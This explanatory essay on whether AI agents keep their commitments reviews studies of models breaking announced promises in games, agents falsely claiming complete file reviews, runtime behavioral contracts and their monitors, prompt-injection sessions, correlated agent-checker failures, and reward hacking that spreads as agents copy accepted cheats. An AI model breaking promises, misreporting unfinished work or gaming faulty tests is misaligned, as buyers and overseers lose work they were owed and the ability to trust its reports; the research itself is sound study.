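An agent that can keep a promise may still choose not to. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games. They told each model which move it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. There was no penalty for breaking an announcement.

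In one game, each of three players has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally, so each token a player contributes returns only half a token to that player. A player that announces five tokens but contributes none ends up 2.5 tokens better off than if it had contributed all five, and each of the others ends up 2.5 worse off.

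On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Many of these departures hurt nobody, because the researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including some that would have been foolish to follow. When a model could gain by breaking its word at the group's expense, it did so 38.4% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for the seller with a $13,000 offer.

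Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from this result. The prompts told the models to maximise their own payout, and the researchers assigned the announcements. Shi and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would also break their own. That is plausible but untested, and a model might instead choose a promise it is willing to keep. They also found that when most models broke a promise, they usually did not acknowledge it in their reasoning. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so the omission is weak evidence that the models had overlooked the promise.

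Agents also report work they have not done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and compared each model's final report with a log of the files it had opened. The files fit within each model's context window, and nobody gave the agents a reason to lie.

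In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had read one distinctive line of it. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with either problem ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

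Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the rates do not apply to all work. In another version, the agent had to delegate parts of the review to helper agents. This increased the number of files read, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A debtor that delegates stays responsible for the result, and these agents often vouched for work that neither they nor their helpers had done.

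A commitment record should therefore not treat a debtor's own report as discharge. It should mark the pump parts as delivered when the courier's scan and a count on arrival confirm it, not when the seller's agent says they have arrived.

### Checking ability before accepting a promise

Penalties and proof of delivery do little about a promise that was impossible from the start, because the buyer learns of the failure only on day six, after it has turned down other suppliers. The buyer's agent should therefore accept a promise only after checking that the seller can keep it.

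The three kinds of empty promise suggest what to check. For the pump order, the seller's agent would have to show that the warehouse has reserved 500 parts, that the dispatch system will release them in time even if the agent is not running, and that the courier has accepted the booking. Each of these backs part of the promise, just as a call to a reminder tool backs "I'll remind you".

A buyer normally cannot run Tang and colleagues' checker, because it reads the agent's setup, which the buyer does not know. The seller's firm, which operates the agent, could run the checker on the agent's outgoing offers. A buyer that does not trust the firm could ask for evidence from a system other than the language model, such as a reservation number it can look up in the warehouse's software.

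The agent's claim that 500 parts are in stock is weaker evidence, but it can still help establish responsibility. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) distinguishes a commitment to bring something about from a commitment to the truth of a statement. A seller whose agent gives a false stock figure has broken the second kind when it makes the offer. If the stock records come to light, the buyer can show this whether or not the parts are delivered.

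Strict checks will also turn away some sellers that could have delivered. A seller with 300 parts in stock and the capacity to make another 200 by day four would fail a stock check, even though it could fill the order. A buyer's agent could accept a production schedule as evidence instead, at some extra risk.

A seller that passes the check on the first day may still be unable to deliver on the fifth. Its agent could reserve 500 parts, win the order, and cancel the reservation on day two when the $13,000 offer arrives. To prevent this, the warehouse would have to refuse to cancel without the buyer's consent, or the contract would have to make cancelling cost the seller more than the $3,000 it would gain.

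## Agent Behavioral Contracts checked at run time

The seller's firm could also forbid its own agent to cancel the reservation, and have software check that the agent obeys. Programmers have written checkable rules like this for decades, using a method called design by contract. Newer frameworks apply the method to agents built on language models, which are harder to constrain because the same instruction can produce different behavior.

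### Preconditions, postconditions and blame

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, explained the method in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992). Programs consist of routines, which are pieces of code that other code can call to do a job. Meyer gives each routine a contract with its callers. The precondition is what the caller must ensure before the call, and the postcondition is what the routine must have achieved when it finishes. Routines that work on the same data belong to a class. A class invariant is a condition this data must meet before and after every call.

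Suppose the seller's warehouse software has a routine that reserves parts:

| Condition | For the reservation routine | At fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The number requested is above zero and no more than the free stock | The caller |
| Postcondition | Free stock has fallen, and reserved stock has risen, by the number requested | The routine |
| Class invariant | Free and reserved stock add up to the total in the warehouse | The class, usually the routine that ran last |

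If the seller's agent requests 500 parts when only 300 are free, the caller is at fault, and the routine doesn't have to fulfill its side of the contract. The routine is at fault if 500 parts are free and it reserves only 50. Programmers can tell which code to repair from the condition that failed.

Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that this method assumes identical inputs produce identical outputs. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may keep a rule 99 times and break it the next time. A contract for such an agent has to specify how often the agent must keep each rule and what should happen when it doesn't.

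### A contract for the seller's agent

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Meyer's method to whole sessions of an agent's work. Its contracts restrict how an agent behaves, whereas Ye and Tan's cap the resources an agent may use. A contract has four components, written C = (P, I, G, R). The preconditions (P) must hold before the agent starts. The invariants (I) apply to the agent's state at every step, and the governance rules (G) apply to its actions.

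Invariants and governance rules can each be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule is a breach. An agent may break a soft rule if it soon complies again. The recovery component R lists corrective actions for broken soft rules.

A short contract for the seller's agent might look like this:

| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The agent can read the warehouse's stock records |
| Hard invariant | The parts promised to buyers never exceed the parts in stock |
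| Soft invariant | Every delivery date says whether it means dispatch or arrival |
| Hard governance rule | Never cancel a reservation behind an accepted order without the buyer's consent |
| Soft governance rule | Answer each message within a minute |
| Recovery | If a date is unclear, tell the agent which rule it broke and have it rewrite the message; after two failures, call a person |

In Bhardwaj's contracts, the postcondition is only that the agent finishes in a state where all its invariants hold. "The buyer has 500 parts" cannot be an invariant, because it is false until the delivery arrives. The firm would have to write a rule such as "if five days have passed since an order, the parts have arrived". Without such a rule, an agent that never sells anything can still fully satisfy the contract above.

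Bhardwaj's software, AgentAssert, checks the rules at every turn. When the agent breaks a soft rule, the software can try increasingly drastic remedies, starting with a corrective prompt and going on to reduce the agent's autonomy, call in a person or end the session. By default, it only reports the violation, and the firm has to supply the corrective actions. In Bhardwaj's experiments with real models, the software logged hard violations without correcting them. If the seller's agent cancelled the reservation under that setup, the firm would have a record of the breach but might still lose the parts to another customer.

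A hard rule protects the buyer better if the software checks each action before it happens. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe AgentBound, a system that does this. It compares a proposed action with the agent's permissions, its owner's signed rules and the rules of the website or service where the action would take place. Each source can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest verdict applies. AgentBound then issues a signed receipt that identifies the version of each rule it applied, so that an outsider can check the decision later.

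### Keeping a contract most of the time

Bhardwaj's central definition, (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, sets a standard that an imperfect agent can meet. It uses two scores for each step t of a session. C_hard(t) is the share of hard rules the agent is keeping at that step, and C_soft(t) is the share of soft rules. An agent satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if both of these hold, given that the preconditions were true at the start:

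- P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p
- P[every time C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a step t′ between t and min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

The first condition requires that, with probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session. The second allows the share of broken soft rules to rise above δ, but the agent must bring it back down within k steps and before the session ends. The probability that the agent does this every time must also be at least p.

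Under a contract with ten soft rules, p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, an agent that breaks three soft rules at step 6 must be breaking no more than one by step 8. It may break that one rule for the entire session, since one in ten is within the tolerance. A firm that cares about a particular soft rule should therefore set δ to zero or make the rule hard.

Recovery matters more in longer sessions. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it completes 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that every violation is repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. Recovery helps only with soft rules. For a 95% chance of keeping all the hard rules over the same 100 steps, the agent's chance of breaking one at each step can be no more than about 1 in 2,000.

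Testing whether an agent meets the standard takes many sessions. Bhardwaj calculates that a common statistical bound requires about 18,445 sessions to estimate an agent's success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs about 159 on average to show that an agent succeeds 95% of the time rather than 90%. Bhardwaj presents this as a 60- to 120-fold reduction, but much of the reduction comes from the sequential test's easier task. For that task, the first method would need only about 2,950 sessions, because an estimate within 2.5 points is enough to tell 90% from 95%.

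### The drift model

An agent may also move away from its instructions gradually over a long session. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score D between 0 and 1, a weighted average of two numbers. The first is the share of rules the agent is breaking. The second measures how far its recent mix of actions has moved from the mix in sessions known to be compliant. The second number could give an early warning, for example if the seller's agent began offering more discounts before it broke any rule about them. The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), gives default weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If an agent is breaking two of twelve equally important rules and the second number is 0.25, its drift is 0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.20.

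Bhardwaj then assumes that drift changes over time according to this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, and γ is the strength of the correction. The correction, γD, is proportional to the drift D. The last term adds random fluctuations of size σ. On average, drift stops changing when α = γD, so mean drift settles at α/γ.

With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.50, mean drift settles at 0.20. If an agent starts with no drift, its mean drift is about 0.13 after two units of time, 0.17 after four and 0.19 after six. Doubling γ, the strength of correction, to 1.00 would halve the final level to 0.10. Individual sessions vary around the mean with a variance of σ²/(2γ). With γ at 0.50 and σ at 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.05 and, by Bhardwaj's formula, the chance of drift above 0.35 is at most about 1%.

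Bhardwaj describes the result as a limit on drift for contracts in which γ is greater than α. That condition ensures only that mean drift stays below 1, the highest possible score. A useful limit requires γ to be several times α. The result also depends on the equation's assumption that correction works and grows stronger as drift increases. Only experiments can show whether real agents behave that way.

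### What 1,980 sessions measured

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in which language models acted as financial advisers on tasks such as retirement planning and debt consolidation. The main experiment used seven models from six companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had 30 six-turn sessions with a contract and 30 without. In sessions with a contract, the prompt included the rules, and the software requested a revision when a reply broke a soft rule, at most once per turn. The other sessions had neither. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked all the replies against the same twelve rules.

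| Average over seven models | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules kept | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Soft rules kept | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |

In Bhardwaj's main results, agents with contracts detected 5.2–6.8 soft violations per session, depending on the model, followed 88–100% of the hard rules, and had drift below 0.27.

The hard-rule figure is an average over rules and turns, not the share of sessions without a breach. Mistral Large 3 scored 88% but broke hard rules an average of 4.23 times per session, and the definition treats even one violation as a breach. Without a contract, it scored 84%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91% without a contract and 95% with one, and the other five models showed no significant difference. The software did not correct hard violations, so these gains probably came from showing the models the rules.

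Another 720 sessions included an attack, such as a message telling the model to ignore its instructions. Models with contracts still followed at least 91% of the hard rules after the attack. Bhardwaj does not report the equivalent figure for models without contracts, so the contracts may have contributed little to this result.

Checking the rules took less than 10 milliseconds per action, not counting the time the judge took to read the reply. Bhardwaj planned to compare the judge with a human expert on 100 sessions but gives no results. Phrases in the contracts such as "violated constraints" set off the content filter on Microsoft's Azure platform, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj softened the language and switched to a less restrictive filter.

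### Violations that the baseline "missed"

Bhardwaj says that agents without contracts missed every soft violation, but these agents had no detector, so they could not have caught any. It is more useful to know whether they committed violations. Bhardwaj ran the same evaluator on their sessions afterwards and found between 0.00 and 0.30 soft violations per session.

At face value, agents with contracts broke more soft rules than agents without them. The rules in the prompt may have changed how the models wrote, or the evaluator may have worked differently on live sessions than on recorded ones. Bhardwaj calls the difference a "transparency effect" and compares it to the way software tests reveal bugs without causing them. The comparison fails because the same checks found almost nothing in the sessions without contracts.

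The violations were also strangely regular. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 per session, almost exactly one per turn, and the reported effect size fits 28 sessions with exactly six violations and two with seven. It looks as if the model broke a single rule nearly every time because of something in the experiment, rather than committing a variety of lapses.

The drift results have similar problems. For all seven models, the reported drift equals the share of rules broken, so the mix of actions seems not to have affected it. Bhardwaj reports no drift for agents without contracts, reasoning that they had no contract to drift from. But the same calculation on those agents' published compliance scores gives an average drift of about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for agents with contracts.

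The limit of 0.27 comes from 240 longer sessions of twelve turns, in which the highest drift was 0.264. In Bhardwaj's model, an agent that starts with low drift should drift fastest at the beginning and then level off. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, staying near 0.083 for eight turns and then rising to 0.169 by the twelfth. Drift might have kept rising in a longer session, so these results don't establish 0.264 as an upper limit.

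The most direct test of recovery was an experiment that removed parts of the contract, with 600 sessions on four models. Each model's average drift was the same to three decimal places with and without recovery, and GPT-5.2 committed 6.07 soft violations per session either way. If correction held drift down, drift should have risen without it. A combined reliability score fell by about 0.2 without recovery, but recovery counts toward that score, so it would fall even if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

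Drift was identical even when Bhardwaj removed every rule from the contract, although a score based on broken rules should have changed. Bhardwaj describes these results as coming from separate runs, but they look more like one set of sessions scored in several ways. Either way, the results provide no evidence that recovery reduces drift.

Bhardwaj also tested the software on 200 artificial scenarios, and it found every violation. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, this shows only that the software applies its own rules correctly, because the scenarios already contained the facts it needed, such as whether a reply included personal data. In real use, something else has to work out those facts. The stock records can show whether the seller's agent has promised too many parts, but another language model would probably have to judge whether a delivery date is clear.

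### Can an attacker exploit recovery?

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, object to recovery on security grounds. Their system, RiskGate, blocks an agent when its behavior moves too far from normal. One of their principles is that automatic interventions may only tighten restrictions. They argue that recovery in Bhardwaj's framework breaks this principle, because in threshold-based systems it means loosening the threshold after a violation.

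Suppose a system blocks an agent when its measured drift exceeds a threshold τ of 0.085, and the agent's drift is currently 0.080. RiskGate calculates the remaining safety margin as (τ − drift)/τ, which is about 6%. If an attacker provokes violations until the system raises the threshold to 0.160, the margin becomes 50%, although the agent is behaving as before. The agent now appears much safer, and it can drift almost twice as far before the system blocks it.

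In Bhardwaj's framework, recovery responds to a broken soft rule with a series of corrective actions. Loosening the rule would be a serious weakness, but none of the listed strategies does this. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the same definition in the sequel. Marín and Chaudhary would accept contracts whose recovery component stops the agent and calls a person, and Bhardwaj's strategies already include both steps.

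The objection does apply to an extension Bhardwaj suggests for future work, in which contracts would adjust p, δ and k based on an agent's record. If repeated violations made a contract more lenient, an attacker could cause violations on purpose to weaken it. A contract that could only become stricter would avoid this.

If restrictions can only tighten, however, a series of false alarms might leave the seller's agent unable to accept any order above 50 parts until someone at the firm intervenes. Marín and Chaudhary accept this risk because a person can undo a wrongly blocked action but not a data leak. Their system also includes a learning algorithm that can slowly tighten or loosen thresholds as evidence accumulates, though they have not yet measured how well it works.

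### Contracts that state acceptable outcomes

Song proposes a contract with five parts, which fills some of the gaps in Bhardwaj's:

| Part | For the seller's agent | Closest part of Bhardwaj's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Context and preconditions | A confirmed buyer and an up-to-date stock record | Preconditions |
| Input domain | Orders for parts in the catalogue | None |
| Acceptable outcomes | A confirmed order, an honest refusal or a handover to a person | None |
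| Verdict | A program checks the quantities, and a language model checks the wording | The monitor, which is separate from the contract |
| Operating envelope | Limits on time and cost; no disclosure of customer data | Governance rules |

The acceptable outcomes partly restore Meyer's postcondition. Because a language model can complete a task in many ways, Song specifies a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. An agent that ignored every order could keep every rule in the contract above, but it would fail this one.

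Song also requires the agent to distinguish missing evidence from a negative answer. If the stock database fails to respond, the seller's agent must say which information is missing and either withhold its answer or pass the decision to a person. It must not conclude that the warehouse is empty or full. This rule would prevent some promises that the seller cannot keep.

Song would run each test scenario several times before a new version of an agent goes into use, and count the scenario as passed only if every run succeeds. This is demanding, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would pass eight runs in a row only 66% of the time. Each contract also names a person in the business who is accountable for it, which Bhardwaj's framework does not require. Song did not test any of this in a controlled experiment, and describes Bhardwaj's evidence as stronger than anything in Song's own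 paper.

### Withheld effort

A monitor can only check the rules that somebody wrote. Bhardwaj warns that a firm with a few shallow rules may see high compliance scores and wrongly conclude that its agent is behaving well. Rules against poor effort are especially hard to write, because an agent can do bad work without doing anything forbidden.

Suppose the seller's agent puts less work into inquiries from one region than into comparable inquiries from another. It answers every message on time and breaks no rule in its contract, but it gives up on delivery problems it could have solved. As a result, it closes 20% of the sales in the first region and 30% in the second.

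No single lost sale would reveal the gap, because the agent loses most sales in both regions. The firm could notice it only by comparing many similar inquiries. A buyer would find this much harder, because it sees only its own dealings with the agent.

Song's acceptable outcomes would help only partly. They include honest refusals, so an agent could avoid filling an order by falsely claiming that the stock database was down. The contract would at least require the agent to name the missing information, and the firm could then check the log to see whether the database had failed.

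## Testing whether agents' contracts can be combined

A buyer rarely depends on a single agent. The pump order might pass through a sales agent that accepts it, a warehouse agent that reserves the parts, a packing agent that has them boxed and a shipping agent that books the courier. Each agent could keep its own contract and the parts could still arrive late. The reliability of the whole order depends on how well the contracts fit together and on whether the agents tend to fail at the same time.

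### Fitting one contract to the next

Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to check whether components fit together. *Pacti* (2023) sets out the standard definition of a contract as a pair of assumptions and guarantees. The component must deliver its guarantees whenever its surroundings meet its assumptions. For example, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that guarantees to issue refunds only up to an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the service supplies a wrong limit, the agent has not broken its contract.

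*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) points out that when two components are combined, each is part of the other's environment. One agent's guarantee can therefore satisfy another agent's assumption. Suppose a sales agent guarantees that every order has a valid part number and a quantity within the free stock. If the warehouse agent assumes exactly that, the firm can test the two agents separately and still know that they work together.

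Agents can also depend on each other in a circle. The sales agent may need an up-to-date stock record from the warehouse agent, which can keep the record current only if the sales agent reports every order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each agent rely on the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own. This can work for rules that forbid something, because the first agent to break its rule does so while the others have kept theirs, so their failures cannot excuse it.

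Bhardwaj, whose framework covers a single agent's rules and recovery, also gives four conditions under which the contracts of two agents in sequence combine:

| Condition | What it requires | How the pump order could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface compatibility | The second agent accepts the form of the first agent's output | The sales agent writes "five hundred", but the warehouse agent accepts only digits |
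| Assumption discharge | The first agent's guarantees, plus any rule for the handoff, ensure the second agent's preconditions | The sales agent passes on an arrival date, but the shipping agent needs a dispatch date |
| Governance consistency | The second agent's rules forbid nothing that the first agent's rules allow | The sales agent may split an order into two shipments, but the shipping agent may not |
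| Recovery independence | The second agent's preconditions still hold after the first agent corrects a violation | The sales agent fixes an unclear date by reissuing the order under a new number, which the warehouse agent cannot find |

The third condition rules out some sensible arrangements. For example, a firm that lets its sales agent offer discounts but forbids its shipping agent to do so fails the condition as written. The software does not check any of the conditions, so the firm has to check them itself.

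*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes an environment for contracts built from modules, each with its own tools. It reuses the mathematical proofs about each module, but someone still has to check that the modules are compatible each time the combination changes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying every possible arrangement of agents. One reason is that problems such as collusion and confusion over roles arise between agents and do not show up in any one of them.

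The four conditions are enough if every agent always keeps its contract. Language models sometimes break theirs, so Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition, independence. Once the second agent has received a compliant handoff, its chance of keeping its contract must not depend on what happened inside the first agent. The firm can then multiply the probabilities. If five agents each succeed 95% of the time and the four handoffs between them each succeed 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 71% of the time (0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴).

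Bhardwaj assumed that agents would meet this condition if they ran on separate instances of a language model or used different providers, but warned that agents sharing a model might not meet it. The first paper did not test the assumption.

### When failing together helps and when it hurts

Suppose each of the four agents handling pump orders succeeds 90% of the time, and an order arrives on time only if all four succeed. If their failures are independent, 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of orders arrive on time. If they aren't, the figure could be anything from 60% to 90%. Out of 100 orders, each agent fails on ten, so 60 arrive on time if the failures all affect different orders, and 90 do if all four agents fail on the same ten.

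Suppose the firm has a second agent check the warehouse agent's work, and each fails on 10% of orders. An error gets through only if both fail on the same order. That happens on 1% of orders if the failures are independent, but on up to 10% if they are not, because the checker could miss every error the warehouse agent makes.

| | Independent failures | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents in the chain succeed | 65.6% | 60–90% |
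| An agent and its checker both fail | 1% | 0–10% |

When agents tend to fail on the same orders, which is called positive dependence, the chain is more reliable than multiplying the agents' individual reliabilities suggests, but the checker is less useful. In the first paper, Bhardwaj warned that a shared model would make the figure for a chain too optimistic. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the figure is too pessimistic for two agents that tend to fail together, and they locate the danger in checkers and backups.

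A formula for two agents shows how much dependence matters. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both failure probabilities are 10%, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the failures. A correlation of 0.5 raises this chance from 1% to 5.5%.

### Two agents on 18,000 missions

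Bhardwaj and colleagues tested independence by giving pairs of agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks ("missions"), such as adding up an order or applying a refund policy. Ordinary code, rather than another language model, scored the answers. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting the data.

In every pair, the first agent ran Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and handed its work to the second. The second agent ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from a different vendor (Gemma 3 12B). Each of these three pairings ran 6,000 missions.

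| Second agent's model | Both failed | Only one failed | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 241 | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 823 | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 1,987 | 514 | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio shows how much the odds of the second agent failing rise when the first has failed. It would be 1 if the failures were independent.

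Two copies of the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their outcomes were independent. They both succeeded on 59.7%, compared with an expected 38.1%. This dependence would make the copies unreliable as checks on each other, but it made the chain much more reliable than multiplying their success rates would suggest.

Some of the failures behind the 90% figure may have come from passed-on errors rather than shared weights, because the second agent worked from the first agent's output. The counts are also not a clean test of Bhardwaj's fifth condition, which covers only compliant handoffs, because they include every mission. But passed-on errors cannot explain the results of smaller experiments in which the agents never saw each other's work. In those, two copies of the model still failed together on about 83% of the missions where either failed.

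Some missions were probably also hard for any model of this size. Even when one agent used a different vendor's model, both agents failed on 79.4% of the missions where either failed. These models failed on more than a third of missions, which few firms would accept. When the researchers used the much stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the second agent's failure rate fell from 36.9% to 5.9%.

### Choosing a different checker

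In the main experiment and both smaller ones, switching to a different model weakened the link between failures. Switching vendor as well had no consistent further effect. Ministral 8B is weak and often failed alone, and only because of this do shared failures look more common in the table with a different vendor than with the same one. The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in model strength, and it did not differ significantly between the two vendor conditions.

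This is weak evidence about vendors in general, since each condition used only one substitute model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 349 models answering multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, after accounting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A firm that upgrades both its agent and its checker may therefore get fewer errors, but the checker may share the ones that remain.

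Lower correlation between models' errors doesn't help much if the checker is poor. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered this correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the verdicts were read another way.

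Reviews of real work show similar results. Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents for *When Does a Second Model Help?* One review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from using different models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models reviewed code based on correct or mistaken assumptions about a request. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

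For the pump order, a program that compares the quantity reserved with the quantity ordered would be a better check than a second language model. The second model might misread an ambiguous order in the same way as the first, but the program would still catch a reservation of 50 parts for an order of 500. It would not catch an order that the sales agent had recorded wrongly.

### A floor without the independence assumption

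A firm may want to promise buyers a minimum reliability for a whole chain without assuming anything about how failures overlap. The lowest possible figure comes from adding up the individual failure rates, as in the example where 40 different orders failed. For m agents with success rates p₁ to pₘ, it is:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

This floor drops to zero once the average success rate is 1 − 1/m or lower, and a floor of zero is correct but gives the buyer no information. This happens with four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, or ten that each succeed 90% of the time.

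Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose multiplying conditional probabilities instead. The firm measures how often the second agent succeeds when the first has succeeded, and so on for each later agent. In the missions with two copies of one model, the first agent succeeded 60.6% of the time, and the second succeeded in 98.6% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 59.7%, exactly the share of missions in which both succeeded. The method doesn't assume that the agents succeed or fail independently, but the firm has to measure them together. Bensalem and colleagues designed it for layers of checks on one agent and leave groups of agents to future work.

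Another option is to fit a statistical model of the dependence, but this can produce a false guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three agents that each succeed on 600 of 1,000 missions, with each pair succeeding together on 465. A standard model, which attributes the overlap to one hidden common cause, infers that all three succeed on 392. A different pattern fits the same measurements and gives only 330:

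| Out of 1,000 missions (rounded) | Standard model | Another possible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 392 | 330 |
| Exactly two succeed | 219 | 404 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 185 | 0 |
| None succeeds | 204 | 265 |

No amount of data on single agents and pairs can distinguish these patterns. More data only narrows the margin of error around 392, even if the true value is 330. In simulations of the second pattern, a floor that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct 36% of the time with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000.

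Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by considering every pattern that fits the measurements. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure, and a pattern assigns a probability to each. Using linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value that a set of constraints allows, they calculate the lowest probability that all four succeed, given the measured rates and their margins of error. The true pattern is almost certainly among those considered, so the true probability is almost certainly no lower than this minimum.

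They applied this to four copies of one model on 717 missions. The certified floor was 0.2455 when calculated from the success rates of single agents and pairs. Adding the rates at which each group of three succeeded together raised it to 0.4116, because the extra measurements ruled out many of the worst patterns.

All four agents actually succeeded together on 53.3% of these missions. Because the agents all worked on the same missions, the researchers could also have counted the joint successes directly, which gives a floor of about 0.50 at the same level of confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend a direct count where possible. The linear program is useful when a firm has tested parts of a chain together but never the whole chain.

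The method also becomes impractical for long chains, because the number of combinations doubles with each added agent. A floor applies only to the types of mission, model versions and arrangement of agents that were tested. If the courier's firm updates its model, the seller's floor no longer applies, and the two firms would have to run new tests together. The certified floors cover only chains in which every agent must succeed. A firm that relies on a checker needs a ceiling on how often both agents fail, and the simplest way to get one is to test the pair on the same tasks and count how often both fail.

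### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also fail together because they copy each other, and testing each agent alone would miss this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this copying in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agent sessions. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

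Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input. In team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it had passed the visible tests.

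Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose record built up over several rounds, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap may arise because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will probably tempt its teammates. The effect was still large in a more controlled experiment, in which Vaid decided what the record contained. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat.

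Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat's author, 68% still copied it, down from 96%. A rejected entry still shows a working method, and honest code could not pass the test.

Vaid also had an AI reviewer judge the submissions. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. That figure is hard to interpret, because in other experiments about a third of agents cheated when the record was empty and they had read that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that rejection is a weak defense.

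To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents that had a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest.

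No agent cheated on the second problem, which accounted for a third of the sessions. Whether a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show how often cheats would spread in practice.

Warnings worked better when they came early. When the honest planted agents warned their neighbors that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did so if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

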